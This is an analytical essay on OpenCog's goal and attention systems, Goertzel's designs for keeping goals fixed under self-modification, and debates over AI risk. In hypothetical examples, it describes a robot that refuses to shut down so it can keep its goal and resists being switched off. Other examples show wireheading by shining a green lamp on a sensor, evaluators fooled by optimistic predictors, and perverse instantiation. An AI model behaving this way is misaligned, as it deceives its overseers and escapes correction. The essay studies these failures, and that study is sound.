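These experiments come closest to testing the goal system, because OpenPsi uses the same demands to set the urgency of top-level goals. If a robot's emotions change sensibly when its circumstances do, the software is probably keeping track of its demands. But a robot with a nearly empty battery could show something like fear and still allocate its STI to a bad plan for finding an outlet. To test the economic part, the developers could have given two robots the same goals and procedures, let one allocate STI and the other follow a fixed list of priorities, and counted how often each let a demand fall out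 of range. Cai and colleagues reported results about emotions, which don't show how two such robots would compare.

### Helgason's assessment

Helgason (2013) provided an outside assessment in *General Attention Mechanism for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a doctoral thesis at Reykjavík University. He reviewed a dozen AI architectures and found virtually all their attention mechanisms incomplete. Many only filtered data, without controlling what the system then did with it. Many also dealt only with information from outside and ignored the system's internal states. His committee included Pei Wang, and his examiner was Joscha Bach, whose MicroPsi had supplied some of the ideas for OpenPsi.

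Helgason called OpenCogPrime's approach somewhat unusual because it treats attention as a kind of knowledge about what should receive resources from moment to moment. He accepted that ECAN had worked on small problems but thought that questions about scaling it up were still open. He also suggested that the architecture's modules were so varied that it could be very difficult to get them to work together.

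Of his general complaints, the one about internal states hardly applies to OpenCog, because ECAN assigns importance to a remembered face or a half-finished inference just as it does to something the robot has just seen. The complaint about control is more serious. In 2008 the software did not yet track the importance of MindAgents, so the economy could influence what the system worked on but did not determine which kind of processing it used.

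Helgason also worried that Wang's system, NARS, takes the priorities of its original tasks from outside. He thought this was acceptable for a program that answers questions, but a loss of autonomy for one that controls a body and has to deal with many more tasks. The same objection applies to the 2006 plan to have programmers allot STI to each top-level goal. OpenPsi partly avoids it because a goal's STI rises and falls with the robot's needs, but programmers still choose the needs and their target ranges.

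Helgason's design had separate components for judging whether information was relevant to a goal and whether it was new. The 2016 experiment on the smokes problem used only something similar to the novelty component. But Helgason evaluated his design by analysis and conceptual argument, so he had no experimental results to compare with OpenCog's.

The 2016 experiment bears on his question about scale, though it was not a reply to him. The time PLN needed did not grow in proportion to the number of irrelevant people. But the experiment tested only one small problem with a few kinds of relation, which Goertzel and colleagues called a toy. They said they were already trying to use the same feedback to keep a system on topic during a conversation.

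### What the developers had built

In his 2012 overview, Goertzel described the design as "partially implemented" and referred readers to a separate guide for the maturity of each component. The developers did not claim to have finished the goal system. According to OpenCog's *Roadmap* for 2011 and 2012, the plan loosely followed the timelines of several projects that used the code, and the developers hoped to hire new staff in computer vision and language processing with money from a fundraising drive.

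The attention economy (ECAN) was among the more complete parts of the system. The code for importance values and for spreading them along links ran in the experiments of 2009 and 2016, and the developers kept it afterwards. OpenCog's attention repository, which dates from 2019, lists ECAN as the method "currently implemented" and mentions the agent that diffuses importance.

OpenPsi only partly implemented the design. It ran well enough to control a virtual robot, but a later description of OpenCog's main repository calls it "a mashup of two unrelated ideas". The same repository contained several chatbots with bodies, and one of them, Ghost, could accept visual input and control a robot's movements. Such chatbots may still have been following rules that programmers wrote for each situation, so they are not evidence that goals were allocating artificial currency to actions.

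Goertzel's overview also lists the claims a reader should accept to find his approach viable. One is that a system can handle goals well by storing them as explicit knowledge and allocating attention among them economically, and that PLN and ECAN together are a good way to do this. The experiments showed PLN and ECAN working together on a problem about smokers. None of the experiments used requests for service, the mechanism meant to connect goals to the rest of the system, so the case for it still rested on the design documents.

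## Proposals for keeping a goal fixed under self-modification, 2008 to 2014

Between 2008 and 2014, Goertzel worked on how a system that rewrites its own code could keep its goals. He first asked which goals might survive repeated rewriting, then designed a fixed outer program, or meta-architecture, to hold a goal steady while the programs inside it changed. This work was theoretical, and none of OpenCog's experiments involved a system rewriting its own code.

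### Goal drift as a repeated mapping

Goertzel (2008), in *On the Preservation of Goals in Self-Modifying AI Systems*, described goal drift as a gradual process in which an AI starts with a top-level goal, modifies its own code, and eventually has different goals because the changes had unintended consequences.

He treated each round of self-modification as a mapping from the machine's current goal to the goal it will have afterwards. If F is the mapping and G is the original goal, the goal after three rounds is F(F(F(G))), which is still G if F(G) = G. A machine won't rewrite itself the same way every time, so he suggested using results from the theory of iterated random functions, in which each step applies a randomly chosen mapping.

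As a toy example of what such results could establish, suppose that only the weight the goal gives to human welfare can change, and that it starts at 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. If each rewrite adds an independent random error of about 0.01 in either direction, the errors partly cancel, and the weight typically moves by about 0.1 over 100 rewrites. If every error is downwards, the weight reaches zero after about 80 rewrites.

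If each rewrite also moves the weight halfway towards 0.3, the weight falls from 0.8 to 0.55, then to 0.425, and soon stays close to 0.3. Random errors no longer build up, because every rewrite halves what is left of the earlier ones. But the weight would have ended up near 0.3 from any starting point, so a proof that a machine's goals converge also has to show that they converge to something close to the goal the programmers chose.

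Goertzel also considered goals that refer to themselves, such as "help people, and keep this goal". He represented them with hypersets, which he later used in a theory of consciousness (Goertzel 2011). Unlike an ordinary set, a hyperset can contain itself, so it can represent a goal that includes its own preservation. He used multi-objective optimization, the mathematics of pursuing several objectives at once, to handle the goal's different parts.

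He thought this analysis made it plausible that important, humanly desirable goals would survive repeated self-modification. But he called the analysis "semi-rigorous at best", warned that the equations didn't prove anything, and left open how serious goal drift would be in practice.

One reader replied that adding a goal of self-preservation should be expected to make a machine slightly less helpful, because it would have to trade helpfulness against keeping its goals and would use resources to defend them. The extra goal would be useful only if the machine were likely to overestimate the benefits of abandoning helpfulness. For example, a machine might be able to help people more by handing its work to a better machine and shutting down. It would do this if it cared only about helping people, but it might refuse if it also wanted to keep its own goal. The reader accepted Omohundro's argument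 that keeping a goal is nearly always the best way to achieve it, but asked why a machine should keep it in the exceptional cases.

### A changing machine with a fixed parent

In *Chinese Parent Theorem* (March 2010), Goertzel called a system "steadfast" if it keeps pursuing the same goals over a long period. A steadfast system need not be good, since its goal could be to make paperclips. Goertzel treated the choice of a beneficial goal as a separate problem.

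Yudkowsky wanted a proof that a Friendly AI tries to maximize a certain goal function, given its beliefs, and that it preserves this property as it modifies itself. The proof would not show that the machine's actions have good results in the physical world. Goertzel thought such a proof might not be very hard if the machine could not modify certain basic parts of itself. A friend told him that such a machine needed a traditional Chinese parent, who would watch it from outside and keep nagging it about its original goals. He realized that his design already had something similar and named it after this parent.

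Suppose a robot looks after Anna's greenhouse, and its goal is to keep her tomato plants alive. The Operating Program controls what the robot does now, while the Searcher looks for better programs. The system compares programs using a Predictor, which estimates how likely a program is to lead to a given future, and a Goal Evaluator, which scores each possible future by how well it fulfils the goal. These futures include the state of the robot's own programs as well as the state of the greenhouse.

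The Predictor can be wrong, so the system needs a way to check it. The Historical Repository records the robot's past actions, internal states and surroundings. The Tester uses these records for backtesting, which means checking how well a Predictor would have predicted what has already happened. For example, if the robot watered the plants at noon last July and they died, a Predictor that would have predicted their survival gets a lower score.

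The Metaprogram runs the whole process. It uses the Searcher to find a Predictor that does well in the Tester's checks. It also uses the Searcher to find an Operating Program that does well according to the Predictor and the Goal Evaluator. The Metaprogram looks for a better Searcher too, judging each candidate by the quality of the programs that candidate finds. A fixed rule divides computing resources among these searches.

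The system can keep replacing its Operating Program, Predictor and Searcher, even if they become too complicated for its builders to understand. The Metaprogram, Tester and Goal Evaluator stay the same. In this version, Goertzel placed the Goal Evaluator outside the machine.

### Scoring a program that has rewritten the goal

Everitt, Filan and colleagues ask in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) whether agents that can modify themselves will want to. A highly intelligent system might change its goal to something easier to achieve, and so escape its designers' control. Goertzel's design is meant to prevent this by scoring every new program against the old goal.

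Suppose the Searcher finds two programs for the greenhouse robot. Program A includes its own rewritten evaluator, which counts plastic tomato plants as living ones. It would neglect the real plants and buy plastic replacements. Program B would look after the real plants fairly well. For simplicity, suppose the plants either all live, which the fixed Goal Evaluator scores as 1, or all die, which it scores as 0. The Metaprogram then scores each program by its expected utility, using these values as the utilities.

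An accurate Predictor gives the real plants a 0.2 chance of surviving under A and a 0.7 chance under B, so these are also the programs' scores.

| Evaluator and Predictor used | Program A | Program B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed Evaluator, accurate Predictor | 0.2 | 0.7 | B |
| A's own evaluator, accurate Predictor | 0.9 | 0.7 | A |
| Fixed Evaluator, wrong Predictor | 0.8 | 0.7 | A |

Program A would score 0.9 by its own standard, because the greenhouse would almost certainly contain plants of some kind. But the Metaprogram doesn't use that standard, so A loses.

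The last row shows what happens if the Predictor wrongly gives the real plants a 0.8 chance of surviving under A. The Evaluator still scores a greenhouse full of dead plants at zero, but the Metaprogram installs A, which will probably kill the plants. The goal hasn't changed, but the system is mistaken about how to achieve it.

Searching through more programs can make such mistakes more likely. Suppose the Predictor badly overrates one program in every 1,000. If the Searcher finds 10,000 candidates, the Predictor will badly overrate about ten of them, and the Metaprogram picks the candidate with the highest score. A Predictor that is accurate for almost every program could still overrate the one the system chooses.

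Goertzel described the winning program once as the one with the highest probability of achieving the goal, and elsewhere as the one with the maximum expected achievement. The two criteria agree here because the plants all live or all die, but they can differ if the goal can be partly achieved. If one program is certain to save 90 per cent of the plants and another has a 20 per cent chance of saving them all, the first has the higher expected achievement, but only the second could achieve the goal completely.

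### GOLEM

Goertzel (2014) published the design in a journal under a new name, *GOLEM*, short for Goal-Oriented LEarning Meta-Architecture. The paper appeared in a special issue that opened with an article on the risks of general AI by the philosopher Vincent Müller and included a paper by Omohundro. Goertzel now described the aim as preserving a system's initial goals "while radically improving its general intelligence". He hoped for a system that would probably be beneficial and "almost surely not destructive".

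Builders could wrap GOLEM around many kinds of AI. GOLEM also had a role for a powerful but specialized probability estimator, which suits the Predictor's task of forecasting a program's results without choosing or running the program.

Goertzel's *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) describes GOLEM more fully. If GOLEM started from OpenCog, OpenCog would provide the first Operating Program, Predictor and Searcher. The system could then replace all of OpenCog's mechanisms for pursuing goals, including requests for service. Keeping the goal would no longer depend on an Atom retaining its meaning while everything linked to it changed, a problem that had worried Goertzel in 2002. But the Goal Evaluator would need the goal in a form it could use to score whole futures, and OpenCog's top-level goals are not in that form.

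The 2021 description also includes a Memory Manager, which decides what to store in the Historical Repository and what to delete to make room. The Memory Manager is a practical necessity, but the system can replace it, which creates a weakness. If a new one happened to delete most records of plants dying, an over-optimistic Predictor would do well in backtesting even with an unchanged Tester. Something must therefore protect the evidence the Tester uses as well as the Tester itself.

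Goertzel distinguished a fixed GOLEM from an adaptive one. The Metaprogram, the Tester, the Goal Evaluator and the structure of the Historical Repository never change in the fixed version, while the adaptive version can change everything. He thought the fixed version would be easier to prove safe but the adaptive version would learn better. He also found it peculiar to constrain an advanced system permanently with requirements set by much less intelligent ones.

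In an adaptive GOLEM, errors can accumulate again. Suppose it accepts a new Goal Evaluator whenever the current one finds that their verdicts match for 99 per cent of futures. Each replacement would look safe, but if each changed the verdict on a different 1 per cent of futures, the fiftieth would differ from the original on about half of them.

### The argument for steadfastness

To be steadfast, the design also needs a goal that includes preserving the meta-architecture. The Goal Evaluator then gives a lower score to any future in which the system has altered its Metaprogram, even if the tomatoes are thriving.

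A proof could then go through the rounds of self-modification one at a time. The Metaprogram chooses the program with the highest score. Programs that would interfere with the fixed parts score badly, so it chooses one that leaves them alone. The next round begins with the same fixed parts and the same goal, so the same reasoning applies. Goertzel thought one could very likely prove such a result, assuming that the Goal Evaluator works correctly and nobody interferes with the hardware.

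Listing preservation as one subgoal among others isn't enough. Suppose it counts for 0.2 of the score and the plants count for 0.8. A program that replaces the Metaprogram and saves every plant scores 0.8, which beats the 0.56 + 0.2 = 0.76 scored by a program that keeps the Metaprogram and saves 70 per cent of the plants. The Goal Evaluator would have to give preservation more weight, or give a score of zero to every future with an altered architecture. But the zero-score rule would also make the robot reject a better Metaprogram, the kind of drawback that the reader of the 2008 paper had pointed out.

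The assumption about hardware is also problematic, whichever way it is read. If it means only that outsiders leave the machine alone, the robot might still find a way to alter the chips that store the Goal Evaluator. If it means that the robot can't alter them either, it assumes an important part of what the theorem was supposed to prove.

Goertzel's two assumptions also leave out the Predictor. The Metaprogram rejects a program that would damage the fixed parts only if the Predictor predicts the damage. Even if each new Operating Program has only a 0.1 per cent chance of causing unpredicted damage to the fixed parts, they have only about a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 replacements. A proof would have to assume that the Predictor is accurate or show that its errors become rarer quickly enough.

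In 2010 Goertzel called the result a vague conjecture and said that he had got partway through a proof before more practical matters distracted him. The 2014 paper offers an "informal but careful argument" that GOLEM "may be capable" of preserving its goals. A proof of steadfastness would not show that GOLEM could improve itself, since a machine that rejects every change is also steadfast. Goertzel acknowledged in *The General Theory of General Intelligence* that it might be hard to prove that a GOLEM starting from OpenCog would improve at a useful rate.

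### Comparison with the Gödel machine

A reader of the 2010 proposal asked how it related to the Gödel machine, an earlier design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* (Schmidhuber, 2009) presents the machine as a mathematically rigorous blueprint for making the best use of limited hardware. Schmidhuber named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed a formula that refers to itself.

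A Gödel machine has a solver, which works on tasks, and a searcher, which looks for ways to rewrite the machine. The machine makes a change only after the searcher has proved that the change is an improvement. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013) notes that nobody had yet implemented a Gödel machine.

For the greenhouse robot, the searcher would have to prove that switching to Program B is better than keeping the current program. Such a proof would prevent many of the mistakes a Predictor might make, but it would have to start from axioms about tomato plants, the weather and the robot's own hardware. If one of those axioms were false, the searcher could prove that a harmful change was an improvement.

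Goertzel called the Gödel machine "obviously infeasible". He thought builders could implement his own design in an equally rigorous and infeasible way, or could use practical program-search methods, which find good programs without any guarantee. But he didn't know how much they would have to assume about those methods to prove anything interesting without a hideously complicated proof. The practical version therefore loses much of the Gödel machine's appeal.

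*Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes a system called AERA that judges a change to itself by observing how the change affects its performance, instead of by proof. This works well when a robot that tends plants wants to test a new way of watering, because it can try the method on one plant and abandon it if it fails. Testing a change to the goal this way is riskier, because the robot would judge the result by its new goal. If the new goal counts plastic plants, for example, the robot would see adding them as a success. GOLEM avoids this by scoring the change with the old goal before adopting it, but it then depends on predicting the change's effects.

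### Deceiving the Evaluator without changing it

Tim Tyler, commenting on the 2010 proposal, said the first thing to prove about such systems was that they won't "wirehead" themselves. The term comes from experiments in which electrodes directly stimulate a brain's reward centre. In a machine, it means pursuing Omohundro's "counterfeit utility", a high score without the intended result. Goertzel replied that his system could do this only by modifying its meta-architecture or its Goal Evaluator, so proving that these would never change would also prove that the system wouldn't wirehead itself.

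This is a good answer to the risk that the robot will rewrite its Goal Evaluator to give every future the highest score. The Evaluator also scores predicted futures rather than the latest sensor readings, so the robot gains nothing merely by painting over a camera, as long as the Predictor predicts the result correctly.

But the Predictor learns from records, many of which come from the robot's sensors. Suppose a green-light sensor reports whether the plants are alive. Whenever its readings differ from the true state of the plants, a Predictor that forecasts the readings will do better in backtesting than one that forecasts the true state. The Metaprogram will therefore select the Predictor that treats a green reading as a living plant. It may then install a program that shines a green lamp on the sensor, even though the Goal Evaluator, the Tester and the Metaprogram are unchanged.

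Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, reviewed such problems in the same journal issue as GOLEM. He concluded that wireheading in sufficiently capable, self-improving optimizers remained unsolved, although many people believed that such machines would choose not to wirehead. His conclusion fits the greenhouse example better than Goertzel's reply does, because a system can keep its architecture intact and still have false information about the world.

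### Futures unlike the past

Even when the records are accurate, some Predictors will pass backtesting by luck if the Searcher tries enough of them. A Predictor that guesses at random has about a one in a million chance of correctly answering 20 yes-or-no questions about past events. If the Searcher tries a million of them, there is a better than even chance that at least one will get every answer right. Longer records would make this much less likely.

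But no amount of past data can show how accurate a Predictor will be in circumstances the data don't cover. One Predictor might predict that the robot will behave the same way after it becomes much more intelligent, while another predicts that it will get around every safeguard. If the robot has never been that intelligent, both may fit its records equally well. Self-improvement makes this problem hard to avoid, because each major improvement puts the robot in circumstances that the Tester's data don't cover. The robot could improve in small steps and collect new records after each one, but it would improve more slowly and could still make an irreversible mistake.

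More recent self-modifying systems have the same difficulty. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) describes how practical systems based on language models have replaced the Gödel machine's proofs with empirical tests. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, modifies its own source code and selects among the resulting versions using benchmarks. The paper warns that better benchmark results alone don't establish safety, or even improvement, beyond what the tests cover. These systems are evidence that self-modification can work in practice without proofs, but not that it would keep a goal fixed.

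### The letter and the spirit of a goal

All of this assumes that the Goal Evaluator is right about what is good. Goertzel considered giving the Evaluator the same architecture as the rest of the system so that it could improve too, but it would then need its own evaluator, which would need another, and so on. He accepted that the series has to end with something that works differently, perhaps a human, hard-wired code, or a procedure he called Coherent Aggregated Volition (CAV), which would combine many people's wishes by computer.

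Each option has a drawback. Hard-wired code stays the same, including any mistakes in it. A person can notice that the goal no longer makes sense, but can't score the enormous number of futures the Metaprogram might need to compare. The system would have to learn to predict that person's scores, and its predictions could be wrong in exactly the cases the person never sees.

Bob Mottram, another commenter, objected that any system with inflexible goals would eventually go extinct. He thought only very vague goals, such as survival, could last in a complex, changing world. Goertzel tended to agree about the long run but was interested in the medium term. He suggested that if people gradually grew into something like gods over 1,000 years, they might still recognize themselves at the end, and that machines that held to humanity's collective goals for that long could help, even if the goals didn't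 last forever.

He also thought that keeping a formally defined goal was probably easier than building a Goal Evaluator that changed the goal's details as the world changed but preserved its "spirit", which he considered very subjective. For example, Anna wants her tomato plants to live because she likes fresh tomatoes. If she develops an allergy to tomatoes, a perfectly steadfast robot would follow the letter of the goal and keep watering them, but the spirit of the goal might require growing cucumbers. If she moves away and sells the greenhouse, the robot would still water the tomatoes, though it is less clear what the spirit requires.

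CAV was one possible answer, since people already adapt their goals as they learn more. But Goertzel expected contact with a superhuman machine to change what people wanted, so the goals of people and machine would develop together in unpredictable ways. If the Evaluator scored a future by what people would want by then, a program could also raise its score by persuading Anna that plastic tomatoes were just as good. Scoring every future by what people want now would remove that incentive, but the Evaluator could not then learn from later, justified changes of mind.

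Goertzel later argued for combining stability with gradual change in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024). Critics feared that a self-modifying system free to update its goals would end up pursuing power or stimulating its own reward. In a passage that Goertzel and colleagues reprinted in 2023, he saw no rational reason to expect this of a GOLEM built on Hyperon. If such systems tended towards any particular set of goals, he suspected that it would be a compassionate one. He offered this as an intuition. Even if it is correct, it gives no assurance that a system would keep its original goals, because its eventual goals would depend less on what its programmers had chosen than on where self-modification tends to lead.

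## Whether the designs contradicted their builders' scepticism, 2010 to 2015

While Goertzel was working out how a machine might keep its goals, he was also arguing in public with people who feared that advanced AI would pursue its goals too well. They pictured a powerful AI as a maximizer, which he thought was misleading. Yet he spent years designing machines with goals at the top. Whether this was inconsistent depends on what he denied. He doubted three independent claims: that disaster was likely, that any goal can go with any level of intelligence, and that maximization describes a mind well.

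### Whether disaster was likely

In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Goertzel (2010) disputed the claim that anyone who built an advanced AGI without first proving it friendly would almost certainly wipe out humanity. He was responding to hostile comments that people influenced by the institute had left on a blog post about his own AI project. He said he had no objection to the institute's existence or to most of its activities.

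Goertzel complained that nobody had written down a clear argument for this claim, so he put one together himself. In his version, an AGI without a provably friendly design would probably improve itself very quickly until it far surpassed people. Most possible minds don't share human values, which are complex and fragile, so the resulting machine probably wouldn't either and would have no reason to keep people around. Goertzel thought the argument made sense for anyone who accepted its premises, but he didn't. He still agreed that advanced AGI carried significant risks.

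Goertzel objected most often to the premise about possible minds. In 2010 Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute gave a guest lecture in a course he was teaching with his father at Rutgers University. As Goertzel remembered it, she told the students that a superhuman AGI would almost surely destroy humanity unless its builders based it on an explicit theory of friendliness. When he asked why, she said that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost never be friendly. He replied that nobody was proposing to build a random mind, and she argued instead that even a small risk of extinction called for great care. In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, who was then running the institute, conceded that the idea was common there and that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it that satisfied him.

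Goertzel was right about random minds, but this doesn't show that a carefully designed mind would be safe. Muehlhauser's own argument didn't mention random minds. He thought that people want something complex that they don't fully understand, so a very powerful optimizer would almost certainly pursue something slightly different. If a slightly wrong goal is as dangerous as a wildly wrong one, it doesn't help much that the builders were trying to specify the right one.

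*Superintelligence* (Goertzel, 2015) reviewed the book of the same name by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, which had brought these worries to a wide audience. Goertzel accused Bostrom of moving from "possible" to "quite likely" without much justification, but he accepted more of the argument than his tone suggests. He tended to agree that an AGI with human-friendly goals would very probably end up with different ones if left free to modify itself. He partly agreed that the new goals would have little in common with human values. He mainly disagreed that this would be likely to end the human race, since a vastly superior machine might go somewhere else and leave people alone.

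Goertzel expected the goal drift that GOLEM was meant to prevent, but doubted that it would be fatal. This doubt doesn't conflict with building a goal-driven machine, because even a perfect maximizer could be harmless if its goal were good, and lacking stable goals wouldn't prevent a machine from being lethal.

### Whether any goal can go with any intelligence

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Muehlhauser and Goertzel debated an earlier version of it in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012). Goertzel thought that what was possible in principle hardly mattered, though he didn't claim the thesis was false. He instead proposed an "Interdependency Thesis", which holds that in the actual world different levels of intelligence tend to go with different goals. In his 2015 review, he compared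 the orthogonality thesis to the fact that the laws of thermodynamics allow a person's head to reassemble itself into a three-headed robot chicken, a possibility nobody worries about.

Muehlhauser couldn't see why a system whose final goal was, for example, to turn every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse would decide that the goal was stupid and change it. Like Omohundro, he expected a system to judge such a change by its present goal and reject it.

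Goertzel gave his best answer in March 2012. He argued that pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computation compared with other intelligent processes, so a real system might always run partly on processes that serve no explicit goal, and these might carry it away from some goals and towards others. This mechanism could make a system lose a goal without condemning it. Similarly, a machine with OpenCogPrime's design could keep trying to make Bob smile after forgetting why his smile mattered. But the same process might wear away a goal about human welfare as well as one about Mickey Mouse, and Goertzel admitted he had only a strong intuition about which goals would be lost.

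They also discussed Bostrom's suggestion that a superintelligence that cared only about calculating the decimals of pi would probably be easier to build than one that cared about human welfare. Goertzel thought such a system would probably lose this goal once it was connected to the real world, because calculating pi may not need superintelligence. One reader replied that people already spend their lives looking for patterns in pi's digits, inventing faster ways to calculate them and building special computers to do it. The example shows that a simple goal can keep a good mind busy, but not that a machine would keep such a goal forever.

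Bostrom also gave a version of Omohundro's argument about basic drives. Some subgoals, such as acquiring resources, would help with a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Goertzel accepted the premise but not the conclusion, because he thought the inference assumed that something like natural selection had produced the agents. He also pointed out that "a wide range" of goals is a much weaker claim than "nearly all feasible" goals, and in 2015 he noted that it could mean 10 per cent or 0.01 per cent. Muehlhauser answered that the argument did not depend on selection, because intelligent systems make plans and would discover which subgoals help by planning.

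Goertzel's OpenCogPrime design supports Muehlhauser on this point because it has a mechanism for producing the kind of subgoal that Goertzel doubted many machines would have. Suppose a robot has three top-level goals: pleasing Bob, finding new things and staying safe. A charged battery makes the robot more likely to achieve each one. Its inference system could discover all three connections, and all three goals could then promise short-term importance (STI) to "my battery is charged". The process requires no competition or evolution.

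In 2015 Goertzel added an argument about competition. Suppose System A can build any successor it can think of, while System B will build only successors that keep its identity and utility function. A has more options, so its descendants should win a struggle for power. This is a good reason to doubt that goal-preserving systems would dominate if many AIs competed, though Goertzel thought such a contest unlikely. But it gives little reason to expect any particular system to give up its goals. If A wants to find new things, a powerful successor that doesn't care about novelty is of no use to it, even if that successor would win.

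### Whether minds are maximizers

Goertzel's designs might most obviously contradict his third doubt. In the 2012 dialogue, Muehlhauser suggested replacing the word "intelligence" with "optimization power", meaning a system's ability to make the world fit its preferences. Goertzel replied that a dog might think of a human as an "eating and mating power". The dog would be partly right, but it would not understand most of what people do. He expected "optimization" to explain about as little of what a superhuman mind did.

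In his 2015 review, Goertzel applied the same thought to people. He argued that human goals shift constantly and have only a limited influence on what people do, and that economists have had trouble fitting utility functions even to economic behaviour. He granted that mathematicians might find a utility function to fit anything a finite system does. But he compared this to the epicycles of Ptolemy, the ancient astronomer whose followers kept adding circles to their model of the planets to make it match the sky. The comparison implies that a utility function can describe a mind but is not a natural or useful way to do so.

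Goertzel also thought the usual mathematical arguments for ideal reasoning didn't apply to real machines. Muehlhauser had recommended logic, probability theory and decision theory as the laws of good thinking. Goertzel answered that the proofs behind probability theory rest on assumptions that only a mind with unlimited computing power could satisfy. One such assumption is that a reasoner who can reach a conclusion in two ways must get the same probability both ways. A robot with OpenCogPrime's design might estimate from memory that a joke has a 0.7 chance of pleasing Bob, estimate 0.4 by analogy with other people, and have no time to reconcile the two. Its choice would then depend on which estimate it happened to make.

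Muehlhauser replied that an ideal can still be worth approximating. Goertzel accepted that probability theory was useful, and OpenCog's inference system relied on it. But he pointed out that no theorem shows that explicitly using the rules of probability is the best way to reason when time and memory are very limited. That seems correct, and it weakens the case that every advanced AI must come to resemble an expected-utility maximizer. It doesn't show that an advanced AI would resemble one less than its weaker predecessors did. A robot with more computing power would have more time to notice that its two estimates of Bob's reaction disagreed.

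Part of the 2015 review is less careful. It says that Bostrom and Yudkowsky view intelligent systems in terms of reinforcement learning, as "reward-maximizers", and attributes many of the dangers they describe to that approach. One of these dangers is what Bostrom calls perverse instantiation, in which a machine achieves its goal in a way that its makers would hate. For example, a machine told to make people smile might paralyse their faces into permanent smiles. Goertzel thought the problem was an argument against certain simplistic designs, rather than against machine intelligence in general.

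Only one of the five examples that Goertzel quotes from Bostrom involves a reward signal. The other four involve goals stated in words, such as making people happy or avoiding a bad conscience. OpenCogPrime could easily have "Bob is smiling" as a goal. If it inferred that a drug or an electrode would make Bob smile more reliably than a joke, it would rate using one as a good way to achieve that goal. Goertzel hoped that a machine could absorb complicated human values by living among people, without anyone stating them as a formula, but he conceded that it could still learn the wrong lessons.

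### Open-ended intelligence

Goertzel took his alternative to the maximizer from David Weinbaum (also known as Weaver) and Viktoras Veitas, both of the Global Brain Institute in Brussels. In 2015 they proposed a theory of "open-ended intelligence", which Goertzel thought was much closer to the truth than Bostrom's account.

Weinbaum and Veitas ask how an agent comes to exist, whereas most definitions of intelligence start with an agent and a goal and ask how well the agent achieves it. They start with a population of different things that affect one another. When two don't fit together, each changes in response to the other until they do. Some settle into a group that exchanges information and becomes distinct from its surroundings. This group is a new individual, which can become part of a larger group in the same way. Weinbaum and Veitas call the whole process intelligence, and they see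 it in evolution, brain growth, slime moulds, beehives, and human societies with their technology.

A beehive is perhaps the easiest of these to picture. No bee has a plan for the colony, and each responds to the bees and flowers near it, yet the colony finds food and defends itself as a single thing. An observer may find it useful to say that the hive has a goal of storing honey, but nobody gave the hive that goal before it existed. In open-ended intelligence, goals arise along with the individual that has them, and they can change when it does. Weinbaum told Goertzel that competence and goals develop together and "cannot seriously be decoupled", a stronger claim than the Interdependency Thesis.

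Goertzel connected this to child development. As children grow, they get better at achieving the goals they had as babies and also become interested in different things. He thought a machine built to maximize its original goals no matter what could never develop in this sense. It might discover that those goals rested on a poor understanding of the world, but it would have no way to act on the discovery.

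OpenCog has some features that fit the theory. Its Atoms and MindAgents form a varied population whose members act on one another, Hebbian links join Atoms that are often important together, and map formation can turn a group of Atoms into a new one. These features continue the psynet model of the 1990s. But OpenCog's programmers supply its top-level goals before it has had any experience, and Weinbaum and Veitas leave prior goals of this kind out of their definition.

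The theory implies little about whether a machine would be safe. Goertzel called evolution "extremely cruel and wasteful", and if evolution is an example of open-ended intelligence, such intelligence can produce parasites and mass extinctions. The theory also does not rule out the behaviour that Omohundro predicted. Goertzel describes an open-ended intelligence as still pursuing various goals, even if it later drops them. A machine that pursues a goal for only a year may still collect resources and resist being switched off during that year.

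### What Loosemore said about other builders

Like Goertzel, Richard Loosemore objected to utility functions. Loosemore, who had been designing AI systems for 25 years, defended a paper on AI motivation in an online discussion in 2015. He said that his critics couldn't imagine controlling an AI except with a "utility-function-based goal stack", and that a fairly large community of people who built real AI thought this approach too unworkable ever to be used. A goal stack is a list in which the system puts each new subgoal on top and returns to the one below when it has finished. Loosemore said that he had rejected the idea himself in the mid-1980s, and that every AI builder at the symposium where he presented the paper felt the same way.

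Loosemore named four other people who were designing real AGI systems, and said that three of them, including Goertzel, completely accepted the logic of his paper. This is second-hand evidence about Goertzel's views, and it is vague, because someone can accept a paper's logic without agreeing with everything its author later says about it. In his own review that year, Goertzel described OpenCog as far more goal-driven than any human. He could have agreed with Loosemore that no real AI would run on a utility function and a stack, since OpenCogPrime has neither, but he had clearly not given up on explicit goals.

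Loosemore said most builders instead used a planner with several goals and improvised machinery to check its plans. His own approach was to let many constraints shape a plan at the same time, somewhat like a neural network running backwards from an abstract idea to its details. He said most of the AGI designers he knew hadn't yet reached the point of needing to think about motivation. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence, because people who haven't built a motivation system can't have learned from experience which kinds work.

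Several readers replied that a machine can have a utility function that nobody coded. One said that the programmers of such a machine don't know what its utility function is. Another said that Google Maps can be described as getting more utility from shorter routes, but that nobody worries it will blackmail the president into building a new road. This reader concluded that saying every AI has a utility function is technically true but misleading, because the usual warnings apply only to some AIs. A third asked why anyone would expect an AI to obey von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms unless somebody had designed it to.

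Google Maps is a good example, but it supports Loosemore less than it may seem to. The program does maximize something definite. It is safe because it chooses only among routes on an existing map, so blackmail is never an option. OpenCogPrime was supposed to invent new procedures and carry them out in the world, so its safety would depend less on whether its programmers had written down a utility function than on which procedures it could discover.

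### The case for a contradiction

Goertzel defined intelligence in his first book, *The Structure of Intelligence* (1993), as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments. In 2015 he said he still used this as a working definition when building AGI systems. By this standard, every improvement to OpenCog makes it better at achieving goals. If the project succeeded completely, OpenCog would be extremely good at achieving complex goals, which is very close to what Muehlhauser meant by optimization power.

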